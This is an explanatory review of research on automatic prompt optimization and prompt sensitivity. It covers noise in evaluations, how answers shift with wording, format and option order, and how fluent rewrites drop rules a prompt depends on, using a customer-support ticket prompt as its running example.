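Here $p_{nk}$ is the chance that prompt $n$ leads to a correct answer on question $k$, $p_n$ is its average over the questions, and $\bar p$ is the average of $p_n$ over all prompts. The first term, the response noise, shrinks as the total number of responses grows. The second term is the real difference between prompts.

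The researchers measured the differences between prompts and the noise, using 16 prompts and 128 responses per question. On IFBench, the instruction-following test, the differences between prompts were larger than the noise. Adding questions reduced both at about the same rate, because a prompt that helped with one instruction tended to help with others. On AIME, the mathematics competition, the noise was larger to begin with. Adding questions reduced the differences between prompts faster than it reduced the noise, because different prompts worked best on different problems.

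The proposed remedy, p1, keeps only the few training questions on which accuracy differs most between prompts, after subtracting the response noise. It then uses reinforcement learning to train the rewriter on those questions, with more responses to each. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025 after training on questions from AIME 2024, with Qwen3-4B as the target model.

| Method | Training questions | Accuracy |
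|---|---|---|
| No optimization | – | 47.03 |
| GEPA | 30, half of them for validation | 46.87 |
| Reinforcement learning | All 30 | 47.24 |
| p1 | 4 | 48.23 |
| p1 | 2 (first pair) | 54.01 |
| p1 | 2 (second pair) | 50.10 |
| p1 | 1 (two separate trials) | 47.81 and 44.95 |

A gain of seven points from two questions is surprising, and the best prompt also helped on other competitions and with a larger model from the same family. But the two pairs gave results four points apart, and a single question led to overfitting. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the best gain was only 1.4 points. On IFBench, p1 scored 37.41 with 16 questions and 35.37 with one, both below the 39.46 from training on all 64.

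Filtering may therefore help a rewriter learn on mixed tasks, but it is unsuitable for choosing the final prompt. Sampling many responses to two questions gives a precise score on those two but little information about performance on the rest.

### Results that change from run to run

The same optimizer can return very different prompts when rerun with a different random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. In *MAGE*, Singh (2026) ran several methods repeatedly on hard arithmetic problems, using 30 problems for training, 50 for testing and GPT-4o-mini as the target model. The MAGE variant in the table extends GEPA by selecting for brevity and safety as well as accuracy.

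| Prompt | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.4 | 2.7 |
| Fixed, general step-by-step instruction | 68.0 | 2.5 |
| Fixed, written for maths | 70.0 | 2.5 |
| GEPA | 34.0 | 7.0 |
| MAGE variant, 3 candidates per round | 39.3 | 4.7 |
| MAGE variant, 5 candidates per round | 55.6 | 17.5 |

Going from three candidates to five raised the average by 16 points but almost quadrupled the standard deviation. The five-candidate result comes from only three runs, compared with five for the others, so its standard deviation is very uncertain. Even so, someone who ran this optimizer once could easily report a success or failure that another run would not reproduce.

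Both fixed prompts beat every reflective optimizer in the study, without any training. Singh attributes GEPA's loss to overfitting on 30 problems, but this may be only part of the explanation. The original prompt scored about 33% on the training problems and 62.4% on the test problems. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, so the fixed and optimized prompts may not have been scored in quite the same way. On a set of logic problems, GEPA's average equalled the original prompt's. Despite the doubt about scoring, it makes sense to try a good handwritten prompt before running a search.

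### What reduces the problem

Adding validation items reduces the noise, but slowly. In the ticket example, the standard error falls from 10 points with 20 tickets to 5 with 80 and 2.6 with 320. Running each ticket several times averages out random variation in the replies, but not the error that comes from which tickets were sampled.

Because every item uses a trial, Liu and colleagues adjust the number of items to the task. Their optimizer first runs the original prompt on 16 items to measure how much the scores vary, then picks a sample size that should give a standard error of about 10 points. Graduate-level knowledge questions needed about 23 items, while a less noisy task needed only 10. With a limit of 250 trials and two candidates per round, the optimizer can run 11 rounds if it tests each candidate on 10 items, but only four if it uses 25.

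Trying fewer candidates also helps. With 20 tickets and independent errors, the highest score among 16 equally good prompts is about 18 points above their true accuracy, compared with about 11 points among four. A shorter search can miss a better prompt, but perhaps not often. When Hu and Tang had Qwen3.5-4B improve a one-sentence prompt, the first round produced at least 90% of the final gain. Over whole runs, none of the stricter rules they tested for accepting edits beat keeping the best-scoring prompt, partly because strict rules also reject real improvements.

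Scoring the winning prompt on fresh items, ones not used to select it, gives an unbiased estimate of its accuracy. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that scoring the winner on the items used to select it gave results 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference, on average. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final prompts on 64 fresh items. This removed the average bias, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items. If a team uses its fresh items to choose between several finalists, it needs another set to measure the one it picks.

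The original prompt should also stay among the candidates, as it does in GEPA. Mitra and Mahmud's optimizer drops it after the first valid edit, and two of the 17 new prompts it returned scored below the original even on validation. Keeping the original helps only partly, because in the worked example one of ten worse rewrites usually outscored it. The final comparison on fresh tickets should therefore include the original, and the shop should keep it unless the new prompt is clearly better. In a test by Giummarra and colleagues with Qwen3.8-27B on HotpotQA, GEPA returned the original prompt, so accuracy did not fall. SkillOpt accepted an edit that raised its selection score by 15.6 points but lowered its score on new questions by 3.2.

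## How much wording and format change a model's answers

A rewrite can keep every rule in a prompt and still change the model's answers. A language model calculates its reply from the exact sequence of tokens (words and word fragments) it receives. Using a synonym, adding a blank line or reordering the examples changes that sequence and slightly shifts the probabilities of the possible answers.

Usually the shift is too small to matter, but some tickets are close calls. If a customer writes "My parcel never came and I want this sorted out", the model may rate `delivery` only slightly above `refund`. Let $x$ be the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, and let $m(x)$ be the lead of the top category over the next one. If a rewrite changes $x$ to $x'$, then for small changes

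$$m(x') \approx m(x) + \nabla m(x)\cdot(x'-x)$$

The answer flips if the second term is negative and larger in size than the lead. On a clear-cut ticket the lead is large, so the same rewrite doesn't change the answer. The formula is a Taylor expansion, a standard way to estimate how a function responds to a small change in its input. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses the same technique to explain why prompts with the same meaning can produce different outputs.

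### The early studies

Some of the first evidence came from Lu and colleagues in 2022. According to a review in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), they found that reordering the worked examples in a prompt could greatly change a model's accuracy. The best order for one model often did not suit another.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) describes two later studies of formatting and paraphrase. Sclar and colleagues built FormatSpread, which varies only superficial features such as separators, capital letters and spacing. Accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning. Mizrahi and colleagues then tested paraphrases on 20 models and 39 tasks, with more than 6.5 million instances in total. Wording changed both the scores and which models ranked highest.

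### Paraphrase

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of change on the same questions. It used GPT-4o to paraphrase each question in six multiple-choice benchmarks by changing its vocabulary, its sentence structure, or both freely. Human annotators rated about 98% of the paraphrases they checked 4 or 5 out of 5. Other versions of the questions had typos, added text or padding.

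The table shows six of the eight models. The last four columns give the drop in accuracy, in points, under the most harmful version of each kind, so they show bad cases rather than typical ones.

| Model | Original accuracy | Paraphrase | Added persona, emotional phrase or explanation | Padding | Typos, spacing, missing words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
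| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 5.7 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 16.5 | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 0.0 | 14.8 | 21.6 | 9.4 |

Good paraphrases did very little harm, except with GPT-5. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) found larger losses with two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model answered about 600 school science questions from the ARC benchmark, first as written and then as reworded by the other model. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points in all four comparisons.

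The quality of the paraphrases probably explains part of the difference. Navarro Carranza's automatic checks rejected a rewording only if it was empty, much too short or identical to the original. A manual inspection then found some that had added or dropped information. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a paraphrase that changes the meaning. Llama 3.1 correctly answered a question about the city where the Blue and White Niles meet, but failed when asked for the "geographical location". The reworded question no longer specifies a city, so the failure is probably due to the rewording rather than the model.

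Razavi and colleagues also had models predict whether they would answer a given wording of a question correctly. Llama 3.1 8B predicted correctly for fewer than half of the prompts from one trivia dataset and about 17% of those from another, because it nearly always predicted success. This is a reason to doubt that a rewriter can read two wordings and tell which will work.

All three experiments changed the question, but a prompt improver changes the standing instructions. The experiments with whole templates, described below, are closer to what happens to the ticket prompt.

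### Formatting and separators

Su and colleagues changed only the character separating the worked examples in a prompt. They tried 30 characters, including the line break, the comma, "#" and "&". The table gives the difference in points between the best and worst character on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge).

| Model | MMLU | ARC | CommonsenseQA |
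|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |

GPT-4o had an even larger spread of 45.6 points on MMLU.

The gap between the best and worst scores can come from a single bad choice. On CommonsenseQA, Gemma scored 65.0% with the question mark as the separator and between 79.0% and 81.4% with each of the other 29 characters. The tested character replaced the line break, so the examples ran together in a way that few developers would write. The line break was among the best choices for most models, possibly because it is the most common separator in at least one large set of training data that Su and colleagues examined.

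Telling the model which character separated the examples in the prompt often helped a lot. It raised Llama 3.1 70B's average on CommonsenseQA from 52.2% to 77.8%, but its ARC average by only 1.5 points. In a separate task, Llama 3.1 8B had to look up an entry in a list. Its attention score for the right entry, which measures how much that part of the text influences the output, was 25% higher with line breaks than with spaces.

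### Order of examples and options

Multiple-choice tests make it possible to change order without touching any wording. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) rotates the options so that each appears once in every position, and calls an item flipping if the model's choice changes. If $F$ is the share of flipping items, and $A_s$ and $A_t$ are the accuracies under any two of these orders, then

$$|A_s - A_t| \le F$$

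An item whose answer never changes is either right in every order or wrong in every order, so a change in accuracy between orders means that some answers changed. But accuracy can stay level even when many answers change.

That happened when Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, shuffled the options in 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. All eight models in the study reason before answering, and five are shown here.

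| Model | Original order | Shuffled | Regressions | Recoveries | Items changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 3 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 5 | 6 | 1.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 32 | 32 | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 63.1% | 130 | 129 | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 150 | 158 | 29.7% |

Much of the change in the two small models' answers is probably noise. When Ku ran the same questions five times without changing the order, one model gave the same answer all five times on only 45% of the questions, and the other on only 35%.

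The order of options can also affect whether a model gives a definite answer. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes a test of social bias in which one option is "unknown". The model chose it 92.6% of the time when it came first and about 95% of the time otherwise. The overall effect was small, but 7.8% of items switched between an answer and "unknown". The category list in the ticket prompt is also a set of options, so a rewriter that sorts it alphabetically could change how often the model picks `other`.

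Order seems to matter less when a prompt has many more worked examples than the three in the ticket prompt. Su and colleagues cite work by Bertsch and colleagues, who found in 2024 that models given hundreds of examples became much less sensitive to their order.

### Padding and added text

Romanou and colleagues tested padding by putting five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text. Quotation marks usually lowered accuracy the most. They cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9% and Qwen3 8B's from 78.5% to 62.0%. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 1.9 points with quotation marks and gained slightly with spaces or line breaks.

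Adding a persona, as prompt improvers often do, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 14.8 points, GPT-5's by 4.0, Claude Opus 4.5's by 1.0 and Qwen3 32B's by 0.4.

Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in correctness comes from changes to the prompt rather than differences between questions. For question $i$, let $p_i$ be the share of versions that the model answers correctly, and let $\bar p$ be the average of these shares. The part due to the prompt is then

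$$\Pi = \frac{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}{\bar p(1-\bar p)}$$

on a single benchmark. A question that is always right or always wrong adds nothing to the numerator. The share was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. Each version ran only once, so random variation is included. The versions also included heavy typos, which a rewriter would be more likely to fix than to add.

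### The case that sensitivity is a scoring artifact

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks. For each benchmark they used 12 templates written by GPT-4o, which differed in instruction wording, option labels and how they asked for a reply.

They scored the results in two ways. The first used the usual automatic methods. For multiple-choice questions, this was likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to the options without having it write a reply. For two open-ended benchmarks, code extracted the answer and compared it with the correct one by fixed rules. In the second, Gemini 2.0 Flash received the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and judged whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer.

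Under likelihood scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the judged range as 17 points, which is impossible with so small a deviation and is probably a misprint for 1.7.) The judge also made the rankings of the four open models much more consistent, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

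An automatic scorer can do as well as the judge if it accepts equivalent answers. On mathematics problems, where the scorer recognized equivalent expressions, the rankings were about as stable as under the judge. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC made little difference.

Human graders mostly agreed with the judge, but they also found that for many questions, the template changed whether the answer was right. They graded answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, and only 73% of the questions were consistently right or consistently wrong, even with careful grading and random sampling turned off. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 52%. Two templates would differ on fewer questions than twelve do, but regressions and recoveries can still cancel out in the average. Hua and colleagues show that average accuracy is much steadier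 than earlier work suggested, but not that individual answers are steady.

The wording of the judge's own prompt may also affect its verdicts, and *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that researchers should measure whether it does. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under two judge prompts with the same meaning on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on seven. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) reports that small wording changes can move a judge's alignment score by 1 to 5 points. But those judges had harder tasks, such as choosing the better of two responses. Checking a reply against a known answer is easier, and the human grades support Hua and colleagues' judge.

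### How much the scoring explains

Likelihood scoring alone produced a 65-point range for Gemma, almost as large as FormatSpread's 76. A gap that large therefore does not by itself show that a model can no longer do the task.

The separator results are open to the same doubt. Su and colleagues used generated replies for GPT-4o because its interface did not provide the necessary probabilities, which implies that they used likelihood scoring for the open models. They searched GPT-4o's replies with a different text pattern after the standard one failed to extract answers. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% but scored 33.0% with the question mark as the separator, which looks more like unreadable replies than lost knowledge. Still, the change in attention suggests that separators do have some effect on how a model uses its examples.

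In *Brittlebench*, the models could reason freely, but the scorer counted only a letter inside an answer tag. This probably explains some of the accuracy lost to padding. With worked examples in the prompt, quotation marks reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy to 10.7%. Guessing among four or five options would score 20% to 25%, so many of its replies probably had no answer the scorer could read. Paraphrases had little effect under the same scorer, which fits Hua and colleagues' view that models handle new wording well.

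Changes of meaning are a more likely cause of models' lower accuracy on paraphrased ARC questions than scoring is. Navarro Carranza thinks the rigid answer format caused some errors, but the original questions used the same format, so it is a weak explanation for the difference.

### When the artifact is a real failure

A judge would accept the reply "Category: refund" in place of the JSON object, which is correct for a study of what the model understands. In the shop, the same reply breaks the output contract, and the customer waits as long as if the model had misunderstood the request.

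*Brittlebench* reports a similar case in programming. When stray spaces split words in the prompt, models copied the splits into their code and wrote `numbe r` for `number`. The intended logic was still there, but the code did not run.

The strict score for a rewritten prompt should come from the same parser that the pipeline uses. A second score from a more tolerant parser helps to find the cause of a drop. If only the strict score falls, the rewrite has changed the form of the answers, and restoring the format instruction may be enough. If both fall, the model is choosing worse answers.

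### Training models to ignore the wording

Sadrieh tried to reduce sensitivity through training. Four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters learned from 48 datasets and then took tests on 11 others, with several human-written templates for each. Sadrieh compared two gaps between the best and worst template. One uses each template's average score on a dataset, and the other is calculated for each item separately and then averaged:

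$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{gap between template averages}}{\text{average gap on single items}}$$

$\rho$ is the share of item-level variation that does not come from some templates being better overall. If two prompts each get half the tickets right, but not the same half, their averages are equal and $\rho$ is 1. If one prompt gets every ticket right and the other none, $\rho$ is 0. The average $\rho$ was 54%. Choosing the prompt with the best average cannot remove this part of the variation, because the best wording differs from item to item.

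During training, different wordings of the same example often produced opposite adjustments to a model's parameters. For 57% of the parameters in one model, at least two wordings produced adjustments in opposite directions. Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, discards the smallest fifth of the adjustments from each wording. For each parameter, it then picks the direction with the larger total and averages only the adjustments in that direction.

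This method nearly halved the variation between wordings in the two smallest models. One of them lost some accuracy, and the other became more accurate than any other version of that model. The method lost its advantage on the two 8-billion-parameter models, where Sadrieh trained only small added components. Mixing all the templates during training gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models but reduced the variation only a little.

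These results also complicate Hua and colleagues' argument, because likelihood scoring made the gap between the best and worst templates smaller here. Sadrieh's main score measured word overlap between the generated answer and the reference, which can penalize a correct answer that is worded differently. But in the outputs Sadrieh inspected, the models kept to the expected format and sometimes chose the wrong option. Likelihood scoring can therefore hide real changes in what a model writes as well as exaggerate them.

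### Whether stronger models are steadier

Ku's results are the best evidence that a model's answers can stay steady when the prompt changes. GPT-5's accuracy on the 1,037 questions stayed between 98.6% and 98.8% whether it was given no system prompt, an expert persona with detailed steps, or an instruction to reply with only a letter. Its answers also barely changed when the options were reordered. However, a model that gets almost everything right has few borderline answers that a prompt change could flip, so GPT-5 could be less steady on harder work.

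The evidence on model size is mixed. Going from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B slightly narrowed the separator spread on MMLU and ARC but widened it from 29 to 40 points on CommonsenseQA. Sadrieh's larger models varied much less between wordings on single items than the smaller ones, but they were also trained differently, so size may not explain the difference.

In *Brittlebench*, the two commercial models lost less from padding than any of the open models. But GPT-5 lost more from paraphrases than any of the six open models, including one with 4 billion parameters. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at its usual setting. In a separate test with typos, missing words and extra spaces, reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

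## What a fluent rewrite leaves out

Many rewrites drop rules as well as changing the wording. Suppose the shop pastes the ticket prompt into a chat window and asks for a clearer, more professional version. The invented reply below adds an expert role, formats the list and removes apparent repetition, as prompt improvers often do.

```
You are an expert customer support specialist for an online retailer.

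Analyze the support ticket below and assign it to the most
appropriate category:

- **Billing**: charges, invoices and payments
- **Refunds**: requests for money back
- **Delivery**: shipping problems
- **Account**: login and security issues
- **Other**: anything else

If a ticket covers several topics, choose the category that best
reflects the customer's main concern.

Return your answer in JSON format.

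Ticket:
{ticket_text}
```

This version is shorter than the original and reads well. The table lists what it lost and the effects the shop could expect.

| In the original | In the rewrite | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1: a request for money back is always a refund | "The customer's main concern" | A long complaint about a parcel that ends by asking for the money back goes to the delivery team |
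| Rule 2: unrecognised charges go to the account team | The same sentence, with "charges" now listed under billing | Reports of card fraud go to the billing team |
| The exact category name `refund` | "Refunds" | The program cannot find the category in its table and sends the ticket to the tray |
| One JSON object "in exactly this form and nothing else" | "JSON format" | The model may use another field name or add an explanation |
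| Three examples with answers | None | The model has no reply to copy and no illustration of rule 1 |

These are predictions from the shop's rules and code, and a strong target model might avoid some of the errors. Staff would probably notice the changed category names on the first day, when the tray filled up. If they then corrected the names, they might not notice for weeks that rule 2 was missing, because few tickets report an unknown charge and the program accepts `billing` as a valid answer.

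### Why rewriters drop load-bearing details

A rewriter that sees only the prompt has to judge each line by how it reads, so rule 2 looks like a mistake and the third mention of money back looks redundant. Merging the two rules into a principle about the customer's main concern makes the text more elegant, but the shop wrote rule 1 because that principle puts some tickets in the wrong category.

An experienced employee could fill in what the new prompt leaves out, but a language model falls back on its default behaviour. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often that default is good enough. They collected 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They then wrote prompts that stated only some of these requirements and checked the outputs of Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini against all of them.

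On average, the models met a requirement 22.6% less often when the prompt left it out. Still, in 41.1% of cases, a model met a missing requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for format requirements but 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in certain situations. Rule 2 is conditional, so it is the kind of requirement that models are least likely to meet when the prompt omits it. The format requirements were mostly general habits, such as opening with a summary, so the 70.7% figure doesn't show whether a model would guess the shop's exact category names.

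A rewriter does better if it can inspect what went wrong, at least on unusual tasks. *Simplicity is Enough* describes an optimizer with tools for reading failed runs. With GPT-5 as the rewriter, removing those tools made little difference on public benchmarks but substantially lowered results on specialized company tasks. The researchers suggest that GPT-5 had seen material like the benchmarks in training. It could not have learned how one company handles insurance claims, or which team in a shop deals with fraud.

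A rewritten prompt can be longer than the original and still lose details, for example by adding general advice but omitting an exception. Yang, Shi and colleagues ran prompts with 19 requirements each through OpenAI's prompt optimizer. The prompts' average length grew from about 300 tokens to between 664 and 1,233, depending on the task, while average accuracy changed by between −0.5 and +2.0 points.

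### Answer markers and worked examples

Worked examples often contain the only full demonstration of the output format, so a rewriter that removes them can lose the format too. In three public optimizer runs, MIPROv2 searched for a better prompt for GSM8K school maths problems, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the target model. Each run returned the same instruction: "Solve a grade-school math problem step by step, then state the final answer." The new prompt left out the worked examples and the fixed marker before each answer that, according to notes published with the results, were in the original.

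The published traces include 21 wrong answers under this prompt, each with an explanation. According to most of the explanations, the model solved the problem but wrote the result in a LaTeX box, a formatting command for mathematics, and the scorer failed to extract it. One reply ended with `\boxed{90{,}000}`, which a simple parser could easily misread.

However, the explanations come from the same language model that answered the problems. They are inconsistent about whether the scorer needed the words "The answer is" or a row of hash signs, and they give different causes for two nearly identical answers to one problem. If the scorer had rejected every boxed answer, accuracy would presumably have collapsed, but it fell only from 96.9% to 96.5%. Seven errors per run at 96.5% accuracy implies a test of 200 problems, and the original prompt would have got about six of those wrong. The rewrite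 clearly dropped the examples and the marker, but on these problems this led to about one more error per run, which is less than one standard deviation of the original prompt's score.

### Exact names and conditions

Editors often replace a precise term with a more natural one. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026), Akli, Cordy and colleagues tested how this affects programming tasks. They used GPT-5 mini to alter the 164 short problems in HumanEval, a standard test, and gave the altered problems to ten models.

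One kind of alteration removed a single requirement, which lowered the share of correct programs by 11.8 percentage points on average. For example, an instruction to insert a number "between every two consecutive elements" of a list became one to insert it "into the input list". Another kind kept the requirements but used vaguer words and less informative names, which lowered the share by 7.1 points.

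Function names strongly affected some models' scores. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.6 points higher when only the description changed, but 7.3 points lower when the function's name changed as well. Akli and colleagues suspect that familiar names help models reproduce solutions from their training data. HumanEval is old and widely published, so this effect may be weaker on a company's own tasks.

### Deliberate repetition

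The ticket prompt mentions getting money back in the category list, in rule 1 and in the second example. An editor would probably cut at least one of these, but repeating part of a prompt can help. Most language models process text from left to right, so they process the category list before the ticket. If the whole prompt appears twice, the model can use the ticket from the first copy when it processes the list in the second.

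Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, found that repeating the whole prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons across seven models and never significantly lowered it. The gains were larger when the answer options came before the question. In an extreme case, repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy at finding the 25th name in a list of 50 from 21.33% to 97.33%. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the benefit came from the repeated content.

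The benefit mostly disappeared when the models reasoned step by step. Repetition then helped in five comparisons, hurt in one and made no significant difference in 22. Leviathan and colleagues point out that reasoning models often restate the question anyway. Repeating only part of the prompt may also be less useful. In *Asking Again and Again* (2024), GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 received the same question three or five times, and accuracy usually changed by no more than two points. Cutting a repeated line from the ticket prompt may therefore do no harm, especially with a reasoning model, but nobody can tell this from reading the prompt.

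### Losses over many edits

If a team has a model revise the same prompt every few weeks, small losses can add up. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured such losses in documents in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They asked a model to make a complex change, such as splitting a financial ledger into separate files by category, and then to reverse it. A perfect editor would restore the original document. They did this ten times with different changes, for 20 edits in all, and calculated how much of the content survived.

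The table shows the three best of the 19 models they tested. A score of 100 means that the document came back intact.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |

About 80% of the damage came from single rounds in which a document lost at least ten points, while in many other rounds almost nothing changed. Weaker models mainly deleted content, while stronger ones mainly corrupted it, which is harder to notice because the line is still there.

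Prompts are usually shorter than these documents, and most revisions are less drastic. Length made a large difference. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. The ticket prompt has only a few hundred tokens, so it should lose less. But Laban and colleagues asked for specific changes and expected everything else to stay intact, whereas a request to improve a prompt invites the model to cut.

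### Context collapse and brevity bias

Some agents keep notes on what they have learned and add them to their prompt for the next task. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when a model used a method called Dynamic Cheatsheet to rewrite all of its notes after every task. The tasks came from AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated apps for things like email and payments.

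By step 60, the agent's notes had grown to 18,282 tokens, and its accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% scored by an agent with no notes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues call this context collapse. This single case does not establish how often such collapses happen.

They also describe a slower process, brevity bias, in which repeated optimization drifts towards short, generic prompts. In their example, from earlier research on generating software tests, the optimizers kept producing nearly the same instruction, "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected", which contains nothing about the code to test.

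The GEPA prompt for AppWorld that Zhang, Hu and colleagues give as an example has several paragraphs of specific advice, even though they count GEPA among the methods that favour brevity. Some of that advice was unlikely to help with other tasks. For example, a rule to move files created in March to a folder for Rome probably came from a single training task.

### Adding items instead of rewriting

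Zhang, Hu and colleagues' remedy, ACE, stores notes as a list of separate items and never asks a model to rewrite the full set. Each item has an identifier and a count of how often it helped or did harm. One model call attempts a task, a second draws lessons from the attempt, and a third writes new items. Ordinary code then adds these to the list without changing the existing text. A later step merges items that are close in meaning.

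To measure how much the itemized updates contribute, the researchers ran ACE with and without them, using DeepSeek-V3.1 on AppWorld's standard test tasks. AppWorld groups related tasks into scenarios, and a scenario counts as completed only if the agent succeeds at every task in it.

| Version | Tasks completed | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without ACE | 63.7% | 42.9% |
| ACE, without itemized updates | 67.3% | 46.4% |
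| ACE, with itemized updates | 76.2% | 64.3% |

Itemized updates account for 8.9 of the 12.5 points that ACE gained on single tasks. The version without them still beat the plain agent, so rewriting everything does not always cause collapse.

In the shop, a program that works this way could add a rule about gift cards without letting any model reword rule 2. The merging step is somewhat risky because a rule and its exception can look very similar. In labelling financial documents, stricter and looser merging settings gave accuracies between 73.9% and 78.6%, all above the 70.7% without ACE.

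Long lists of notes also give the model more input to process. On AppWorld, ACE used more than twice as many input tokens per task as the plain agent, although in a test with GPT-5.1 the provider could reuse stored computation for 91.8% of those tokens.

### When leaving something out helps

GEPA's developers present short prompts as an advantage, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues accept that tasks like HotpotQA often need only brief, general instructions. When the task was to write database queries, ACE scored only slightly higher than GEPA, 52.9% to 52.2%, and GEPA did better on the harder queries.

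Stating every requirement in a prompt can make a model follow each one less reliably. When Yang, Shi and colleagues put one requirement in a prompt, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements, GPT-4o's average fell to 85.0% and Llama's to 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted, but the models also met others less often without an obvious conflict. Many were also unnecessary, since the models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from real developers' prompts even when the prompt left them out.

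Removing a requirement can even correct a wrong answer. Akli and colleagues also altered 1,055 competition programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The description, constraints, required input format and sample cases in these problems repeat much of the same information. Removing one constraint lowered the average score by only 0.9 points. With Claude Sonnet 4, the removal fixed 54 programs and broke 69.

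The researchers read the 54 fixed cases to find out why. In 21, they think the constraint's style led the model to read the input in the wrong format. In another 19, it seems to have suggested an unsuitable algorithm. One problem was to find the shortest trip through a set of cities. A limit on the length of the roads, together with a warning about very large numbers, apparently prompted the model to use a formula that works only for certain maps. Without the limit, the model used the correct general method.

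These explanations are plausible, but Akli and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and did not confirm the causes with separate experiments. Chance probably produced some of the 54 fixes, but it is less likely to explain all the improvements, because 14 problems improved for at least two models and got worse for none. Still, Claude Sonnet 4 lost more correct programs than it gained, even on problems with so much overlapping information. On HumanEval, where each problem has only a short description, removing a requirement fixed three of the model's programs and broke 19.

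### Finding the load-bearing parts

The direct way to find out whether a part matters is to remove it and run the prompt again. Let $S(P)$ be the score of the full prompt and $S(P_{-j})$ the score without part $j$. The effect of that part is

$$\Delta_j = S(P) - S(P_{-j})$$

A clearly positive value means the prompt depends on the part, and a negative one means the prompt works better without it. *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025) applied this test to a prompt for calculating the forces in beams. With the full prompt, the model was right almost every time. The researchers then removed the reasoning steps, the complete example, the examples of how to call functions, and the constraints, one at a time, and concluded that every part contributed. The function examples helped with complicated loads, while the reasoning steps helped with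 a type of beam that the prompt did not mention.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives a small example of how such tests can mislead. The prompt gave the size of a puzzle and the speed of the workers, asked for the time in a certain unit, and told the model to report a smaller number than it calculated. The researchers removed each part in turn and sampled five answers.

| Part removed | Answers that changed |
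|---|---|
| Puzzle size and working speeds | 1 of 5 |
| Conversion to the required unit | 5 of 5 |
| Instruction to report a smaller number | 0 of 5 |

The puzzle size and working speeds are essential, but removing them changed only one answer because the model's default guess was usually correct. More test items with different answers would have exposed the guessing. The last instruction had no effect because the model was already ignoring it. A developer who sees zero effect should check whether the instruction is unnecessary or the model is failing to follow it.

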